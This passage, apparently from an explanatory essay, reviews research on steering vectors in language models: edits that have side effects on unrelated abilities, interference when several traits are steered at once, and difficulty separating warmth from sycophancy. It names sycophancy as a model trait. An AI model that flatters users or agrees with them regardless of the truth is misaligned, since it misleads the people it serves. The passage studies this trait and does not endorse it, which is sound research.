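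These results weaken the case for treating successful steering as evidence of a separable internal part. Some weak edits improved unrelated abilities, and reversing their direction removed or reversed the improvement, which suggests that the vectors carried more than their intended concept. The results don't rule out separable influences, though, because a poorly chosen direction can disturb several computations even if a better edit would isolate one. The study also took its 500 concepts from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders, and many such features describe what a text is about rather than what a model pursues.

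### Steering several traits at once

In the maze, the cheese and top-right vectors had roughly additive effects. Turner hoped the same would be true in language models, but combining vectors there has proved harder. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two vectors together reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15% with every method tested. One trait often dominated the other, and many of the answers were somewhat incoherent.

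*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) gives one reason why steering vectors can interfere with each other. Researchers normally find each vector in an unsteered model. Applying one vector at an early layer changes the activations at later layers, so a second vector may no longer match its trait there. Two influences could therefore be separate in ordinary use and still interfere when a tester edits both. To check for this, the tester could extract the second vector again with the first already applied.

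Another approach is to remove the overlap between the vectors by making them perpendicular. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that this reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate, even with perpendicular vectors. Hardly any of the examples used to extract the vectors were warm without also being sycophantic.

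The connection may therefore come from the examples rather than the model. A tester could add answers that are kind but disagree with the user, extract the vectors again and see whether steering warmth still increases sycophancy. If it does, the tester could then look at the model's training. Shard theory predicts that the two traits would be linked if the same kinds of answer had earned reward for both, and that training a second model to be warm while correcting its users should weaken the link.
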